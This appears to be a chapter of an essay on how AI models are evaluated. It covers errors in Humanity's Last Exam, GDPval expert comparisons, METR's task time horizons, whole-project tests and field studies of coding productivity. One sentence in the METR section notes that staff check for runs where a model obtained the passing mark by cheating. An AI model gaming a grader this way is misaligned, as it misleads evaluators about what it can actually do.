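Discarding questions when models matched the official answer made this worse. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to have failed, so the question stays in. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 100 of them have wrong official answers. If models match the official answer on 70% of the sound questions and 5% of the faulty ones, 270 sound questions and 95 faulty ones remain. The share of faulty questions rises from 10% to 26%.

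Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts check the whole exam, with help from several models. They approved 668 questions as they stood, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some repairs affected only the published explanation, which doesn't count toward the score. The table shows results on the text questions before and after the repairs:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, repaired | Corrected questions only, original | Corrected questions only, repaired |
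|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or official answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on those and 10 points overall, so they must make up about a quarter of the test. Its score on the other questions works out to about 40%, well below the 52.5% it got on the corrected ones. We would expect this gap if many faulty questions had survived because models could solve them. Another possibility is that the experts, who could see the models' answers, sometimes accepted a model's mistake as the correction.

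Some repairs are debatable. One question is about speeding up a language model by having a second model draft text, which the first accepts or rejects. It asks how often the first model would accept the drafts if both models were the same. The official answer was slightly less than always, because of tiny differences in how chips do the calculations. The experts changed the answer to "always", which is right in theory, but an engineer might defend the original.

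The repairs didn't change the order of the four models in the table, so the faulty exam could still rank them. It was much less reliable as a measure of how much they knew. If about a quarter of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every question can't score much above 75%. Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% could therefore be close to the highest possible score, unless Anthropic used a corrected version. Penalties for wrong answers would have made the errors distort scores more. With t = 0.75, a model that correctly answered a question whose official answer was wrong would get −3 points instead of 1.

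Humanity's Last Exam avoids several problems with human exams. Its makers didn't have to match a school curriculum or be fair to teenagers. Nobody had to sign a secrecy agreement to discuss the questions, so outsiders could find the errors and publish corrections. The questions were also new to the first models that took the exam, and the makers kept a separate set private so they could check later models for memorization.

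In other ways it is still an exam. It tests expert knowledge but not common knowledge. Its questions are meant to include every fact the model needs, whereas a real patient may leave out a symptom, and they require a short final answer. The main score gives no credit for "I don't know", though the official scoring program also measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A high score doesn't show that a model can do a scientist's work, because the questions were not chosen for how well they predict that ability.

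The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The smaller test is only slightly less precise. A score of 68% has a margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 questions and 2 points with 2,500. The repairs by Zhai and colleagues moved scores by much more, 8 to 12 points.

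## Measuring performance on real tasks

Humanity's Last Exam is still an exam, and Davis wanted AI researchers to look beyond exams altogether. Davis's 2014 list of better goals has six kinds of task:

- understanding textbooks, equipment manuals and stories that depend on physical knowledge
- answering exam questions with essays
- reasoning about variants of a physical situation, such as a chemistry experiment with steel containers instead of glass
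- making plans that require complex physical reasoning
- working with design software
- guiding robots

Davis admitted that success on these tasks is harder to define than a right answer, but thought that measuring the right problem mattered more than measuring perfectly. Language models now routinely read manuals and write essays. AI agents can plan and carry out long jobs on a computer, but robots are further behind.

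Evaluators can measure performance on real tasks by asking experts to compare a model's work with a professional's, estimating the length of the tasks a model can finish, or counting what people produce when they use AI.

### Blind comparison with professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, it chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks were digital.

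Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and the professional's finished work. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

Other experts in the same occupation graded the work on 220 of the tasks. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of finished work, and ranked the finished work. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so judging one pair at a time would take about 2,000 hours of expert work per model.

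Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 paper. Experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. It was strongest on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. OpenAI has an interest in such results, so it is reassuring that the company published a test in which a competitor's model came first. Newer models would presumably score higher.

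This method avoids several problems with exams. It compares models with people who do the job for a living, unlike the February bar candidates whose results inflated GPT-4's ranking. Graders can also judge qualities that an answer key can't cover, and the reasons they give show developers what to fix. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions fully, while for GPT-5 it was poor formatting.

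Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save an expert who tries it once, checks the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to check the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its work beat the expert's 39% of the time. If an expert has GPT-5 try each task first, checks the result, and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but an expert who used it this way would be only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone.

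The expert saves time only if wH is greater than M + R, which here requires the model to win more than about 28% of the time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the expert down.

The formula leaves out the cost of a disastrous mistake. Other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had been judged worse than a human's and rated about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that includes insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis.

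### Where expert grading falls short

Experts often disagree. Two graders of the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random between two options. Reviewers of GPT-5's losses judged its work to be better after all in 23% of their ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a much cheaper model grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, but they don't consider it a full substitute.

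The comparisons weren't completely blind either. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

GDPval's samples are also small. If each of the 220 graded tasks counts as one win or loss, a win rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points. With only five tasks per occupation, the margin for a single occupation is about 45 points, so a law firm can learn very little from GDPval about how well a model does a lawyer's work.

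GDPval tasks are more fully specified than most real work, because each request contains everything the model needs to know. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. OpenAI has also published the requests and files for the 220 graded tasks, so later models may have been trained on them, just as they may have been trained on old exam papers.

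Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that selecting occupations by their share of GDP is a mistake, because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few demanding fields. Their benchmark covers chip design, cybersecurity, biology and eight other areas, but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. The benchmark leaves more room for progress than GDPval, but GDPval would be more useful to someone who runs an insurance office.

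An employer can avoid this argument by testing models on its own work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its staff do, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that led its own index of general capability. Other employers have different work and standards, so they may find the same models good enough. But the result shows why a buyer shouldn't rely on a ranking alone, since even the top model may not be able to do the job.

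### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model may need much less time.

METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do each task while it times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. The model then tries each task six times with tools and a computer, and a program marks the result. METR's staff also look for runs in which the model got the mark by cheating.

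For each model, METR then fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's probability of success and t is the human time. A larger α means a more capable model, and β sets how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. This is much like the curve for an SAT item without guessing, except that the time people need stands in for the item's difficulty. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so if h is the horizon, α = β log₂ h and the equation becomes:

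log(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h / t)

Take Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, or 720 minutes, and its 80% horizon as about 70 minutes. At 80%, p / (1 − p) is 4, so log 4 = β log₂(720 / 70), which gives β ≈ 0.41. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.6 |
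|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |

So a manager shouldn't give a model 12-hour jobs just because it has a 12-hour horizon. It would fail about half of them, and it would fail nearly one in five tasks even if they took only an hour.

A model with a 50% success rate across a group of tasks can succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some of the failures.

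*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* examines the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. If a model had the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of every task, its 80% horizon would be log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the figure is only about 10%. Errors that accumulate over time therefore can't fully explain the gap, and the model probably finds some short tasks hard for other reasons.

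### The latest horizons

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after Opus 4.6 came out, that forecast already seemed much too low to Cotra (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

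By then, the benchmark was close to saturation. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had only an expert's guess at how long a human would take. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to about 61 hours. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter how noisy the measurement was. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

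METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of METR's report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

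### What human time can and can't measure

A time horizon has three advantages over an exam score. It has no maximum, so evaluators can keep using the scale if they can find longer tasks. It is easier to interpret than a percentage, because a reader has some idea of what a programmer can do in two hours. Unlike an exam percentile, it comes with human results on the same tasks under much the same conditions.

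But the time horizon measure assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 software tasks by estimating each task's difficulty from how 26 models performed on it. Longer tasks were generally harder, but between 2 and 30 minutes, length made almost no difference to difficulty. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grow tenfold.

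Outside software, the assumption that tasks are harder for models when they take people longer can fail. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether models would succeed. The car wash question takes a person a few seconds, but dozens of models got it wrong.

The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon.

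The original tasks are also tidy, with clear instructions and a program that can check the answer. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, since people who already know a project would often finish faster.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimated horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so the comparison is better evidence about forecasts than about METR's measurements. Still, a gap that large is a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job a company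 can delegate.

### Whole projects

Freelance projects are closer to ordinary work because clients requested and paid for them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

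That figure and GDPval's 47.6% both date from October 2025, so the large improvement in agents since then doesn't explain the gap between them. The two tests used different agents and different kinds of work, and a task that a professional has described precisely is easier than a whole project. A claim that AI can do "half of real work" or "almost none of it" may therefore depend mainly on which work the evaluator picked.

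Evaluators who test agents on whole projects don't have to guess whether a score on a small task carries over to the full job. But the scores are less informative, because an agent that does nine-tenths of a project well and ruins the last tenth gets no credit, and so two agents of quite different ability can both score near zero. Judging is also slow, since judges have to inspect videos, drawings and working programs, and few clients will let researchers publish the work they paid for.

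### Counting what people produce

Field studies examine what happens when people use AI at work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't.

The researchers counted commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with agents that a programmer directs in conversation, and 180% with agents that work by themselves. Yet the developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases.

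Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the other parts of the job that people still have to do before a program is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means extra AI is a poor replacement for missing human work.

A simple example shows what such a low elasticity does. Suppose output Y depends equally on coding, C, and on human work such as reviewing, H. The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is:

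Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H are both 1, Y is 1. If AI raises C by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise Y to only 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but the 24% rise in Y is close to the increase in releases that the researchers found.

They also found that the number of new apps on four large app marketplaces had risen moderately, but total use had not risen. No exam or benchmark could have revealed this, because the bottleneck was outside the model.

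However, the developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. A developer may adopt a new tool because they are about to start a big project, and matching them with similar developers can't fully correct for this. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, since one release may fix a typo and another may contain a year's work.

Results also vary with the period and the tools. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study by Daniotti and colleagues, who estimated a gain of only 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers became more productive.

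Field studies take so long that developers have usually replaced the tools by the time the results appear. They also measure people and AI together, and the medical studies showed that the effect can depend as much on the users as on the model. A company therefore can't easily use field studies to choose between two models. It would have to run its own trial and randomly assign employees to the models.

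### Choosing a method

The more closely a test resembles the work, the more it costs and the fewer models an evaluator can compare. Using a cheap test therefore makes sense whenever it provides the information the evaluator needs. For example, an exam is enough for a tutoring company that wants a model to solve practice questions, because the exam tests the same task the model will perform.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable method |
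|---|---|
| Can the model answer questions like those on this exam? | The exam itself, with questions newer than the model |
| Which general-purpose models are too weak to consider? | An exam or benchmark that the models haven't saturated |
| Does the model make mistakes that no person would? | A fixed set of easy questions, with every answer published |
| Is its work as good as a professional's? | Blind comparison by experts, with many tasks from that one job |
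| How long a task can it finish without help? | A time horizon at 80% or higher, measured on similar tasks |
| Can it deliver a complete project? | Past projects, judged by what the client would accept |
| Will people get more done, or make better decisions, with it? | A randomized trial with the people who will use it |
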